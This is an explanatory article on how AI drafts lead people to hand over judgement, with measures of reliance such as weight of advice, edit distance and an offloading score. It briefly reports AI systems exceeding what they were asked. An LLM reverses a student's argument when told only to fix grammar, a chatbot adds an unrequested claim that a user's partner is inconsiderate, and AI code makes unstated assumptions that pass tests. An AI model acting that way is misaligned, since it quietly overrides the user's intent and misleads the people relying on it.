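# How AI drafts shift judgement from people to systems under time pressure

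## What does it mean for judgement to pass to an AI draft?

An AI draft is any text that an artificial intelligence system produces for a person to approve, edit or send. It may be an email reply, a meeting summary, a suggested grade or a full report. Today it usually comes from a large language model (LLM), a program such as ChatGPT that generates text from written instructions. Every draft contains judgement calls, which are decisions that could reasonably have gone another way, such as what to include or how certain to sound. Delegation of judgement means letting the AI's decision stand, whether or not the person meant to delegate it. Psychologists, computer scientists and education researchers study when this happens and what effects it has. Much of the public worry is about people in a hurry, but the experiments on time pressure are less conclusive than that worry suggests.

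### A ten-minute appraisal

Suppose that Paul, who manages a small engineering team, has ten minutes left to file a yearly appraisal of Ruth, one of his engineers. He gives an AI assistant access to the team's emails and chat messages and asks for a short appraisal. The assistant returns three sentences:

> Ruth had a solid year. She delivered the billing migration in June and kept the finance team informed throughout. In the coming year she could take a more proactive role in meetings.

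Paul corrects June to July, changes "could" to "might like to", and files the appraisal. Both changes improve it but leave most of its substance unchanged.

| Judgement call | In the draft | After Paul's edit |
|---|---|---|
| Which events count | The billing migration, which produced hundreds of emails | Same event, right month |
| Overall verdict | "Solid", which at this firm ranks below "strong" | Same |
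| How certain to sound | "Informed throughout", as plain fact | Same, though Paul never asked the finance team |
| What to criticise | Her part in meetings | Same criticism, softer wording |
| What to leave out | The weeks she spent training two new colleagues in person | Still missing |

Paul caught what looked wrong in the draft, but he had nothing to correct where Ruth's training was missing. To notice the omission, he would have had to review her year without the draft, which was the work he was hoping to skip. The word "solid" wasn't an error either, so he had no reason to change it. He accepted it from the draft without choosing it himself, though a manager who had thought about it might have picked the same word.

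Ruth is fictional, but managers do work this way. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan and Others Let AI Into Performance Reviews, Cautiously* (2025) reports that JPMorgan decided to let managers use AI to help write reviews, and that bosses elsewhere do so whether or not their employers approve. Dellarocas (2026), in *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews—or Make Them Even Worse*, writes that many managers now polish their reviews with AI. Business Report's *How AI can polish performance reviews, or undermine them*, relaying The Wall Street Journal, cites a figure from the human-resources lobbying group SHRM that about 13% of organisations use AI in the process, and adds that informal use may be higher.

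*Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) describes a request nearly identical to Paul's, which asks for a colleague's main achievements based on emails, chats and shared folders. It argues that no program answering such a request can properly credit someone who stayed up until 3 am to get the work right. The paper does not test this claim, and a system that reads timestamps might well detect the late nights, but it would still have no record of work that left no messages.

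The nearest measured parallel to an appraisal is probably scientific peer review, which also ends in a verdict on somebody's work. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examined reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, where an earlier analysis had classed 21% of reviews as AI-generated or heavily AI-edited. The flagged reviews gave higher scores on average. They put less weight on the clarity and significance of the research, and more on whether others could reproduce it and scale it up. Reviewers who hand the job to an AI may differ from those who don't, which could explain part of the gap.

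The same researchers gave LLMs student essays from 2021 and asked them to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps" America was not ready for self-driving cars, since the perks did not outweigh the cons. An LLM dropped "perhaps" and reversed the reason, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which supports the opposite conclusion.

The choice of sources can shape a draft as much as its wording does. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), researchers had one LLM write two reviews of the same field. The review based on papers the LLM selected was mainstream, technocratic and politically neutral, while the one based on papers the researchers selected was critical and attentive to power. This is a single comparison, but a reader who saw only the first review would have had little reason to suspect that the choice of papers had set its politics.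 Choices can also go unnoticed in AI-written code. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) reports a mean of 3.8 unstated assumptions per task in such code, some of which lead to programs that pass their tests but do something the developer did not want.

People mostly set the goals themselves and leave many of the smaller decisions to the model. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) traced who introduced each goal and each specific requirement in 638 real conversations with chatbots. Users did 75–89% of the goal-setting overall, but the models introduced about 33% of the specific requirements in academic writing and 47% in data analysis. Another LLM did the scoring, though manual checks on a sample found it over 90% accurate. The logs come from older systems such as GPT-4o, and many of the requirements were technical details rather than judgements. Still, the pattern fits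 Ruth's appraisal, since Paul decided that she should have one but the verdict came from the assistant.

### Terms for what Paul did

Reliance is the extent to which a person's final answer or text depends on the AI's output. Paul's reliance is high because almost nothing of the appraisal would remain without the draft. However, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that a match with the AI's output does not show reliance if the person's first answer already agreed with it. If Paul had settled on "solid" before he opened the assistant, the word would be his own even though the draft also used it.

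Overreliance is following AI output when it is wrong and the person could have done better. If the training was Ruth's main achievement, and Paul would have remembered it unaided, then filing the appraisal without mentioning it is overreliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behaviour, not a feeling. Paul may distrust the assistant and still over-rely on it because it saves time. Deleting a true sentence about the finance team out of a general suspicion of AI would be the opposite failure, underreliance. Researchers use the term appropriate reliance for when a person can tell good output from bad and acts on the difference. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adds that someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will get good results without meeting that standard.

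Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. Paul could have looked at Ruth's calendar or asked a colleague, but with a finished text in front of him he did neither. Anchoring is the tendency for a later judgement to stay too close to the first value or version a person sees. Suppose Paul does stop at "solid", finds it a little mean and changes it to "good", but would have written "excellent" if he had started from an empty page. He has then used his own judgement, but he started from the AI's word.

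Two further terms describe how much of the thinking a person hands over. Cognitive offloading means giving a mental task to an outside aid to save effort. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) follows the psychologists Risko and Gilbert in using the term only for narrow tasks, such as doing arithmetic on a calculator, where the person still manages the problem as a whole. Paul would be offloading if he asked for the dates of Ruth's projects and then wrote the appraisal himself. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) coined "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They studied it with reasoning puzzles, not drafts. Paul would be surrendering if he took the three sentences as his own opinion of Ruth.

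Shaw and Nave also distinguish surrender from automation bias. They use "automation bias" for particular errors and "surrender" for a broader habit of no longer deliberating. The distinction is hard to draw in practice. A manager who files a draft unread shows both, and the filed text looks the same whether he read it or not.

### Delegating on purpose and delegating without noticing

Paul might think that the form is a formality and that whatever the assistant writes will do. He would then be delegating the judgement deliberately. Surrender can be deliberate too, as *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) observes of programmers who accept AI code without studying it. Or Paul might believe that he assessed Ruth himself and that the AI helped with the wording. In that case he has delegated the judgement without noticing, which *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction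 for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) describes as a general risk for office workers who let AI produce their work.

There is some direct evidence that people misjudge how much they contribute when working with AI. Kim and colleagues showed ten users an analysis of who had contributed what to their AI conversations, and the users' ratings of the contributions moved by nearly two points on a five-point scale. The sample is very small, and an official-looking analysis might shift people's estimates whether or not the analysis was right. The result suggests that people change these estimates easily, but it is weaker evidence of how wrong they were at first.

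*The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) distinguishes carrying out a task from governing it, which means setting the goal and the criteria, deciding when to stop, and making the final judgement. The person who governs a task need not be the one who writes the text. If Paul told the assistant to rate Ruth "excellent", lead with the training and mention the late migration in half a sentence, the AI would write every word, but Paul would have governed the result. If he instead asked it what a manager should value in an engineer and accepted the answer, the AI would have set the criteria, even if he then typed the whole appraisal by hand.

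### When delegation is sensible, and when it is a problem

Delegation can still be reasonable. Shaw and Nave call surrender "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy. Delegation also makes sense when little depends on the result, or when the task is so routine that a person's attention would add nothing, such as listing completed safety courses in an appraisal. Human input does not reliably improve the outcome either, and a manager who edits a good draft can make it worse. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) cite meta-analytic evidence that people working with AI often do no better than the stronger of the two working alone.

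The argument from accuracy is harder to apply to Ruth's appraisal. Paul cannot justify deferring to the assistant by citing its record on judgements like "solid", because they can't be checked against a correct answer the way a date can.

One risk is that nobody notices an error in the draft. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief with six case citations that an LLM had made up. Anyone could have looked up all six. A false sentence about how well Ruth kept the finance team informed is harder to check, so it is more likely to stay in her file for years.

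Paul is also responsible for a decision he never made. If Ruth asks why her year was only "solid", he has no real reason to give her, though he can probably make one up on the spot. Shaw and Nave warn that users "may not know when or why they have deferred", and someone who doesn't know this cannot properly defend or correct the result.

People can also lose skills gradually. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that some losses matter little. People who use calculators get slower at mental arithmetic, but the calculator is highly reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. They argue that LLMs are different because they affect writing, reasoning and judgement together and are not yet reliable across them. Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopy, where doctors who repeatedly deferred to an AI's recommendations became worse at diagnosis without it. Such evidence is scarcer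 for office work, and Ibrahim and colleagues concede that the known harms from overreliance on LLMs are often isolated cases.

A person can lose a point of view as well as a skill. Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people, some of whom could use an LLM, write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Extensive use of the LLM was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. Participants chose how much to use it, so those who started without a firm opinion may have used it more.

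### Pressure of time and pressure to perform

Paul is under two kinds of pressure that people often don't distinguish. Time pressure means having less time than the task would normally take, and Paul has ten minutes. Performance pressure means knowing that the result will be graded or paid for, or that a mistake would do harm in some other way. Paul knows that Ruth's bonus depends on the appraisal and that his own director will read it. Either pressure can occur alone. For example, Paul would be under only performance pressure if he had a free afternoon to write an appraisal that could end in a dismissal, and only time pressure if he had two minutes to write a line in a leaving card.

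Deadlines and stakes could plausibly have opposite effects, since a shorter deadline leaves less time to check and higher stakes give more reason to check. An experiment on deadlines is therefore not evidence about stakes, and Shaw and Nave tested the two separately.

### Advice on one answer and a whole draft

Most experiments on reliance use advice rather than drafts. They follow what psychologists call the judge-advisor framework, in which a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the AI's, as a share of the distance between the two. If Paul rates Ruth 8 out of 10, sees that the AI proposes 6 and settles on 7, he has moved half of the way, so the weight of advice is 0.5. If he keeps his 8 after seeing the 6, he has rejected the AI's answer, which is called an override.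 Researchers can also put a deliberate mistake, called a planted error, into the AI's output and count how many people catch it.

A draft combines many such answers into one text, and there is usually no first estimate to compare it with. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the standard measures suit drafts poorly because people rely to different degrees on an LLM's words, sentences and topics. Paul kept the draft's criticism of Ruth but softened the wording, and it is unclear whether that counts as following the AI or overriding it.

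Another difference makes it risky to apply results from judge-advisor experiments to drafts. In the experiments, researchers ask participants for their own rating after showing them the AI's, but nobody asks Paul whether the migration was the most important event of Ruth's year. The draft contains an answer to a question he never considered, so a person who resists bad advice well in the laboratory may still accept many bad judgements in a draft. The reverse is also possible, since a text gives its reader context, and one odd sentence can make the reader doubt the rest.

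### When opinions pass over too

So far Paul has handed over a task, but he may also adopt the AI's opinion of Ruth. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) calls this belief offloading, which means using an outside source to form, maintain or revise a belief, intentionally or not. The paper sets three conditions. The first, uptake, is that the person comes to hold the belief because of the AI's output. The second, formation, is that the person reasons from the belief or acts on it. The third, integration, is that the belief persists and keeps guiding decisions in other settings.

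Paul had no particular view of how Ruth behaves in meetings. The draft implied that she is passive, and he now thinks so (uptake). In spring he gives a project to someone "more proactive" (formation), and a year later he still sees her that way, though he has long forgotten where the idea came from (integration). Guingrich and colleagues contrast this with belief delegation, where a person asks for research but draws their own conclusion. In one of their examples, which starts as innocently as Paul's, someone asks an LLM to help word a difficult message to a partner. The LLM adds that the partner has been inconsiderate, and the user starts to treat the relationship accordingly.

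The paper is conceptual and contains no measurements. Its formal definition requires all three conditions, but according to its later discussion, the first two may be enough. Researchers could observe uptake and perhaps a first action in a single session, but they would have to bring participants back weeks later to find out whether the belief had lasted.

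## How can one tell whose judgement a finished piece of work contains?

Whether a person relied on an AI depends on what they would have written without it. Agreement with the AI does not prove reliance, since Paul might have chosen "solid" on his own. Agreement is easy to observe, but nobody can directly observe what the person would have written alone. Researchers have to estimate it, and their measures differ mainly in how they make that estimate.

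The simplest way is to ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers judged images and saw the AI's recommendation only after making a first choice. The researchers chose this order because, when a worker sees the recommendation first and agrees with it, it is unclear whether the recommendation influenced them.

An experiment by Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, shows how much a person's first answer matters. Participants made predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, first alone and then after advice from one, three or five AIs. The share of final answers that matched the AI's (the agreement fraction) was 0.80 with one AI and 0.85 with five. Among cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first, the share in which the person moved to the AI's answer (the switch fraction)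 was 0.33 with one AI and 0.40 with five. That difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that reliance had not increased, but with fewer than 30 people in each group, they could easily have missed a real increase of that size. The averages imply that participants already agreed with the single AI on roughly 70% of cases before they saw its advice, so most of the 0.80 was not due to the AI's advice.

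### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person's estimate moved towards the AI's. Suppose Paul estimates that a project will cost £40,000, the AI proposes £60,000, and he settles on £52,000.

> weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first) = (52 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.6

A weight of 0 on advice means that a person ignored it, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports from earlier literature that people move about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, although 50% would generally be rational if the advice is honest and independent of their own estimate. A weight of 0.6 therefore does not prove overreliance.

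If Paul instead finishes at 64, he has gone past the AI's figure and the weight is 24/20, or 1.2. Many researchers clip such values to 1. Others use a normalised version that always lies between 0 and 1:

> normalised weight = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|) = 24 / (4 + 24) = 0.86

If Paul's final answer is 52, both formulas give 0.6. If it is 64, his weight of advice is 1.2 but the normalised version is 0.86, the same as if he had stopped at about 57. The normalised version also loses the direction of the change. If he finds the AI's 60 absurd and drops to 36, his weight of advice is −0.2, which shows that he moved away from the AI's answer. His normalised weight is 0.14, the same as if he had gone up to about 43.

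Both formulas break down when the first estimate equals the advice. If Paul had started at 60, calculating the weight of advice would mean dividing by zero. The normalised version would also be undefined if he finished at 60, and if he finished anywhere else it would be 0.5, which is meaningless. Near-agreement can inflate the weight of advice, so someone who moves from 59 to 62 after advice of 60 has a weight of 3. Researchers usually drop the undefined cases, but an AI can have an effect in those cases without changing the answer. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants became more confident after seeing advice in most conditions, and deciding how certain to sound is itself a judgement.

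Regression avoids the division by treating each final answer as a weighted average, (1 − w) × first + w × advice, and finding the w that fits best across many cases. Rosbach and colleagues did this with pathologists' estimates. The method works less well when the person and the AI rely on the same information, because their estimates then rise and fall together and their influence is hard to separate. An average weight can also mislead, because it is 0.5 both when everyone in a group goes halfway and when half copy the AI and half ignore it.

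People who work from an AI draft usually make no first estimate of their own, and asking for one changes the task, because a person who has committed to an answer has already thought about the case. Researchers can avoid this by collecting first answers in a separate session. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, had people diagnose the same 40 images of invented creatures twice, first without AI and then with it. However, people are not perfectly consistent, so some answers would change the second time even if the AI had no effect, and the normalised weight counts every such change as reliance.

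### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

None of these figures shows whether the person was right to move. Where a correct answer exists, researchers can separate the cases in which the AI was right from those in which it was wrong. Suppose that Paul sorts 100 job applications by whether the applicant meets the stated requirements. He decides, sees the AI's advice and decides again, with these invented results:

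| Paul's first answer | AI's advice | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Paul followed the AI in 64 of the 70 cases where it was right (91%) and overrode it in 8 of the 30 where it was wrong (27%). But he and the AI initially agreed on 60 applications, and those cases show little about how he uses advice. Schemmer and colleagues therefore introduced two ratios in 2023 that exclude such cases, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out these ratios as counts. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often a person who started wrong and received correct advice switched to it, here 14/20 or 0.70. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often a person who started right and received wrong advice kept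 their own answer, here 8/20 or 0.40.

Neither ratio means much alone, because someone who always copies the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never changes an answer has the reverse. A person who switches at random in 65% of disagreements would average 0.65 and 0.35, and random switching at any other rate would also give averages that add up to 1. Paul's ratios add up to 1.10, so he was only slightly able to tell good advice from bad. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants did no better in a task about speed dating, where the averages with one AI were 0.42 and 0.56. They switched in about 42% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 44% of those where they had been right.

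Studies measure "overreliance" in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* examined 22 studies and found that ten took what it calls the traditional view, in which every wrong final answer after wrong AI advice is overreliance. By that count Paul over-relied 22 times, although in 10 of those cases he had been wrong before he saw the advice. Another ten studies used the two ratios. Johnson's overreliance rate follows the traditional view. He could calculate it even for the round without AI, as the share of people's answers that were wrong on images the AI would later misjudge. The change between the two rounds is therefore more informative than the rate itself.

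The denominator matters just as much. Paul dropped a correct answer for a wrong one 12 times, which is 12% of all his decisions but 60% of the times he could have done so. Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of about 7% for pathologists, but this is a share of all AI-assisted decisions, so it is not comparable with one minus an RSR.

A combined score can also improve while people remain just as bad at catching errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

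Accuracy can also hide a change in how people decide. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses two measures from signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements. Sensitivity is how well a person separates cases that deserve a yes from those that don't, and the decision criterion is how much evidence the person wants before saying yes. An AI that recommends acceptance freely might lead Paul to accept more unqualified applicants and reject fewer qualified ones. His total errors could stay the same even though the AI had changed his standard.

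All measures that separate right answers from wrong ones, including sensitivity and the decision criterion, need an answer key, and there isn't one for the judgement "solid".

### Scoring the person and the AI as a team

Di Santi and Florida propose four measures that compare how well the person, the AI and the two together perform. In an invented example, Paul and the AI are each right 70% of the time alone, and together they are right 72% of the time.

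Di Santi and Florida's Cognitive Amplification Index is the team's gain over its better member, as a share of that member's score. Here it is (0.72 − 0.70)/0.70, or about 0.03. The Dependency Ratio divides the AI's score by the team's, which gives 0.97, and the Human Reliance Index is one minus that ratio. Their rule of thumb classes a Dependency Ratio between 0.8 and 1.0 as AI-dominated. But if Paul had ignored the AI entirely, the team would have scored 0.70 and the ratio would have been 1.0, which still falls in the AI-dominated range. The ratio only compares scores, so it can't show who made the decisions.

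The fourth measure, the Human Cognitive Drift Rate, is more useful. It is the change in a person's performance between two tests taken without AI, divided by the time between them. If Paul's accuracy without AI fell from 0.70 to 0.64 over six months, the rate would be −0.01 per month. Repeated tests can reveal a loss of skill that good team results hide, but without a comparison group they cannot show that the AI caused it.

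So far Di Santi and Florida have tested the measures only in a computer simulation, so their results are not evidence about people. In the basic version, no way of using the AI outperformed the better of the simulated person and the AI working alone, even when the simulated people lost no skill. A gain became possible only after they added a term that let human ability contribute to the joint result.

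### Comparing the draft with the final text

A text has no single number to track, so researchers usually compare the AI's draft with what the person sent. They can start with the share of drafts that people send unedited, which is easy to count. But someone who sends a draft unedited may never have read it, or may have checked every line and found nothing to change.

Edit distance gives more detail. The usual form, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Paul's correction of June to July has a distance of two. Changing "Ruth is now ready for promotion" to "Ruth is not ready for promotion" has a distance of one, and it reverses the verdict. Paul could also have rewritten the whole appraisal:

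> I'd call this a solid year for Ruth. The billing migration went live in July, and finance always knew where things stood. Next year I hope to hear more from her in meetings.

Hardly a phrase of the draft survives, but the chosen event, the verdict, the criticism and the omission are all still the assistant's.

A small edit distance is just as hard to interpret. *StepWrite* (2025) describes a tool that drafts messages from a user's speech. Its users made an average of 1.52 word-level edits when writing new messages and 0.84 when replying, which the paper treats as a sign that the drafts were nearly finished. This is plausible, since the users had supplied the content. For a draft like Paul's, the same figures could mean that he barely looked at it.

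How much of a draft people keep also depends on which draft they receive. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) studied beginners who edited AI-written audio descriptions, the spoken accounts of a film's images for blind audiences. They kept 93% of the drafts from one system and 67% of those from another. The researchers note that text similarity can understate a person's contribution, because a describer may keep a sentence but change when it plays or whether the video pauses for it. Their index, which counts several kinds of change, tracked working time better than Levenshtein distance did.

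*MindCopilot* (2026) takes a related approach, giving factual corrections and changes of meaning more weight than surface edits. In the study's logs of people revising AI suggestions, similarity between the suggestion and the final text was at best a moderate guide to how little effort the editing took. Effort is not evidence of judgement either, since Paul could spend ten minutes polishing the draft's criticism of Ruth without asking whether it was fair.

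Anyone reporting a percentage of retained text also needs to say what it is a percentage of. In *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026), a professional filled in a form starting from an AI draft. The blank form supplied 26% of the ten-word sequences in the completed document, so including them in a comparison would have been misleading. Without that boilerplate, 20.5% of the professional's answer text also appeared in the draft, but only 7.9% of the draft's answer text survived. Half of the answers kept 1.2% or less. The researchers conclude that the draft served as scaffolding rather than text to copy. This is only one document, and a draft used as scaffolding can still determine which points an answer covers.

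Two texts on the same subject will share some phrases by chance. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), in which people wrote advice about a dilemma after an exchange with an LLM, allows for this by measuring overlap twice. It calculates the share of a person's two-word phrases that also occur in the AI messages they received, then does the same with messages that another participant received about the same dilemma from the same provider's AI. If a writer shares 12% of their phrases with the text they read and 9% with one they never saw (invented figures), only the remaining 3 points suggest borrowing.

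Sometimes the AI draft and the finished version can both be compared with a source text. For *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), annotators corrected AI-written clarifications of citizens' contributions to a public consultation. The corrected versions were on average closer to the citizens' own words than the AI's versions were, which suggests that the annotators moved the text back towards its source. Ruth's appraisal had no source text, so perhaps the only thing to compare it with was her year's work.

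### Errors caught, time spent and later recall

Researchers can test checking directly by planting errors in a draft. They should count both the errors people catch and the correct sentences they change, since someone who distrusts everything will catch many errors by accident. The result depends on how obvious the errors are, and a user who spots a false date may still accept an unfair verdict. Researchers could also plant omissions, for example by deleting Ruth's training work from a draft and counting how many managers put it back. Rosbach and colleagues preferred to use a working AI's own mistakes, which are more realistic but harder to control.

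Review time is easy to record but hard to interpret. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), 81 people made a first diagnosis of each case and then heard an AI confirm or contradict it. They took 2.7 seconds on average to make a final decision after confirmation and 6.0 seconds after contradiction. A quick approval may therefore mean that the draft agreed with what the person already thought. A long review doesn't guarantee scrutiny either, because a log records an open window the same way whether or not anyone is reading it. Recording whether the person saw the AI's output at all would also help. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants had to complete an entry correctly within a time limit to reveal one AI's recommendation, which let the researchers distinguish wanting advice from getting it.

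Whether someone later remembers what they approved is imperfect evidence of how much thought they gave it. If Paul cannot remember a week later that he criticised Ruth's part in meetings, he probably gave the criticism little thought. But people also forget decisions they made carefully, and Paul might remember the sentence perfectly because he copied it.

### Giving people opposite drafts

An experiment that varies the draft doesn't need a first answer. Suppose 200 managers receive the same promotion request, each with a randomly assigned AI draft that recommends either approval or rejection. They can edit the draft freely before giving a final verdict. Suppose 70% approve after the approving draft and 40% after the rejecting one. Since the groups otherwise differ only by chance, the recommendation had an effect of about 30 percentage points. With 100 managers in each group, the margin of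 error would be roughly 13 points either way.

If no manager reacts against a draft, about 40% would approve whichever draft they received, 30% would reject either way, and the verdicts of the remaining 30% depended on the draft. The experiment cannot identify which managers belong to that last 30%. A further group of managers working without a draft would show which recommendation had more influence. If 65% of that group approved, the approving draft raised the approval rate by 5 percentage points and the rejecting draft lowered it by 25.

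This design suits drafts well because it works even when no correct verdict exists, and it measures a draft's influence even when managers rewrite the text heavily. However, a 30-point effect is not necessarily overreliance, since a draft may contain a good argument that should change a manager's mind. Researchers can reduce this problem by keeping the facts and arguments identical and changing only the recommendation. They would also need to vary every other judgement call separately, and they could not reasonably assign real employees unfavourable appraisals at random.

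*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) used part of this design. It randomly assigned participants to edit either the human-written abstract of a published paper or an AI-generated one, and measured the edit distance. Reviewers then judged whether each edited version did justice to the original abstract. Both starting texts described the same research, so the experiment tested the effect of a draft's source, not its recommendation. Some co-writing experiments come closer to the opposite-draft design because the assistant favours one side of a question.

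### The Offloading Score

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, estimate the missing comparison with a language model. They want to know how much of the work a person handed over, including planning and checking, even when little of the AI's text remains. They calculate the score in four steps:

1. Software records the user's clicks and keystrokes and takes screenshots.
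2. Language models turn the recording into a list of *n* steps, such as writing a prompt or testing a feature.
3. GPT-5.2 identifies the steps that involved AI and replaces each with the steps an average person would have needed without it. The new list has *m* steps.
4. The score is (*m* − *n*)/*m*, the share of steps that the AI saved.

Suppose someone finishes a task in 10 steps, 2 of them with AI, and the model replaces those 2 with 4 and 8 human steps. These 12 steps and the other 8 make a human-only version of 20 steps, so the score is (20 − 10)/20 = 0.5.

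To test the score, the researchers asked 40 freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. The mean score was 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group (p = 0.018). Simpler measures did not clearly separate the groups. The share of code attributed to AI was 0.152 in the one-hour group and 0.052 in the four-hour group (p = 0.072), and the developers' ratings of mental effort were almost identical.

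This validation assumes that time pressure increases reliance. Padmakumar and colleagues say the evidence for this is robust, but Rosbach and colleagues describe the findings as mixed. If the assumption is wrong, a score that separates the two groups is not necessarily a better measure of reliance. The experiment also cannot confirm that deadlines increase reliance, because the researchers used that claim to judge the score.

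The result also depends heavily on the estimated human-only workflow. The two groups had nearly the same number of AI-assisted steps, 17 with one hour and 18 with four, but a rough calculation from the averages suggests that GPT-5.2 replaced each step with about eight human steps in the one-hour group and about five in the four-hour group. Hurried developers may well have handed over larger pieces of work, which the score is meant to detect. But GPT-5.2's estimates may also assume unusually thorough work. In one example, a developer accepted a set of AI changes to a page's layout, and GPT-5.2 replaced this with nine steps that included running tests and writing a descriptive note for the saved version, both of which a freelancer with an hour to finish might have skipped.

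The researchers checked these estimates. Twenty developers each rated how reasonable five replacements from their own work were on a five-point scale, and over 60% of the ratings were 4 or 5. The scores also stayed similar when the researchers changed the model or reworded some steps. When they swapped 20% of the AI-assisted steps for the human versions, the average score fell by 12.9%, though the formula made some fall almost inevitable.

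Padmakumar and colleagues also asked the developers ten questions about how their own programs worked. Developers with higher offloading scores tended to answer slightly worse (a correlation of −0.145). The correlation strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers excluded a group with high offloading scores and good recall, but they chose this group after seeing the data, so the stronger figure deserves caution. Several people in the group said they had used AI for features they did not know how to build. In interviews, some developers with high offloading scores and poor recall had not known that certain features were in their programs.

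For AI drafts the score has a further limitation, because it treats every step as equal. Choosing the word "solid" might count as one step and formatting the appraisal as another. Someone who governs a task but leaves all the writing to the AI could also have a high score although the judgement is their own. Researchers therefore have to decide what they want to know before they choose a measure:

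| Question | Suitable measure | What it requires or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Did a numerical answer move towards the AI's? | Weight of advice | Requires a first estimate that differs from the advice |
| Can the person tell good advice from bad? | RAIR and RSR together | Requires first answers and an answer key |
| How much of the draft's wording survived? | Edit distance, or overlap compared with an unseen AI text | Leaves out the importance of each change |
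| Did the person check the draft? | Planted errors caught, with a count of needless changes | Covers only the kinds of error planted |
| Does the person know what they approved? | Later recall | Cannot separate forgetting from never having considered it |
| Did the draft change the verdict? | Randomly assigned drafts with opposite recommendations | Gives an average for a group, not an answer about one person |
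| How much of the work did the AI take over? | Offloading Score | Depends on an estimated human-only workflow |
| Is the person losing skill? | Human Cognitive Drift Rate | Requires repeated tests without AI |

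## Why does the final text stay close to the AI's draft?

Paul corrected a month and softened a verb, and the rest of the assistant's appraisal went into Ruth's file unchanged. Experiments show clearly that AI wording survives editing, but the reasons are much less clear. The best-known explanation is anchoring, though psychologists have studied it mostly with numbers. Other explanations are specific to text. People may keep a sentence because changing it takes work, and a finished draft can make it harder to think of a different one. The draft may also have needed few changes because it was good.

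### Starting from a given number

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, demonstrated anchoring by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 and 45 in the group that got 65. The estimates differed by 20 points, about 36% of the 55-point difference between the starting numbers, although participants had seen that their number came from a wheel. Paying them for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

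People can also anchor on a number they worked out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups had probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward too little. Every student had five seconds, so the result doesn't show that deadlines strengthen anchoring.

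The wheel's number had nothing to do with Africa, so any movement towards it was a mistake. But Paul's assistant had read a year of emails, and it may be sensible to stay close to an AI draft that contains real information.

### Two accounts of anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation was insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the given value but don't move far enough from it. As Strack and Mussweiler (1997) describe this account, people adjust until they reach a value they find acceptable. If many values are acceptable, they stop at the nearest edge of the range. Suppose Paul would accept anything from "good" to "excellent" for Ruth. He would move up from "solid" and stop at "good", or move down from "outstanding" and stop at "excellent".

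If this account holds for text, a draft would have the most influence where many versions are acceptable, as with tone, emphasis or an overall verdict, and little influence on a date, where only one version is right. Paul would also end up further from the draft if he kept editing after the text first seemed acceptable.

The main rival account is selective accessibility. Strack, Bahnik and Mussweiler (2016) argue in *Anchoring* that an anchor brings to mind information compatible with it. When Paul reads that Ruth could be more proactive in meetings, he remembers the meetings in which she was quiet. If this is right, the draft will influence even the sentences Paul writes himself, and he could delete the criticism, start again from memory and still end up writing about meetings.

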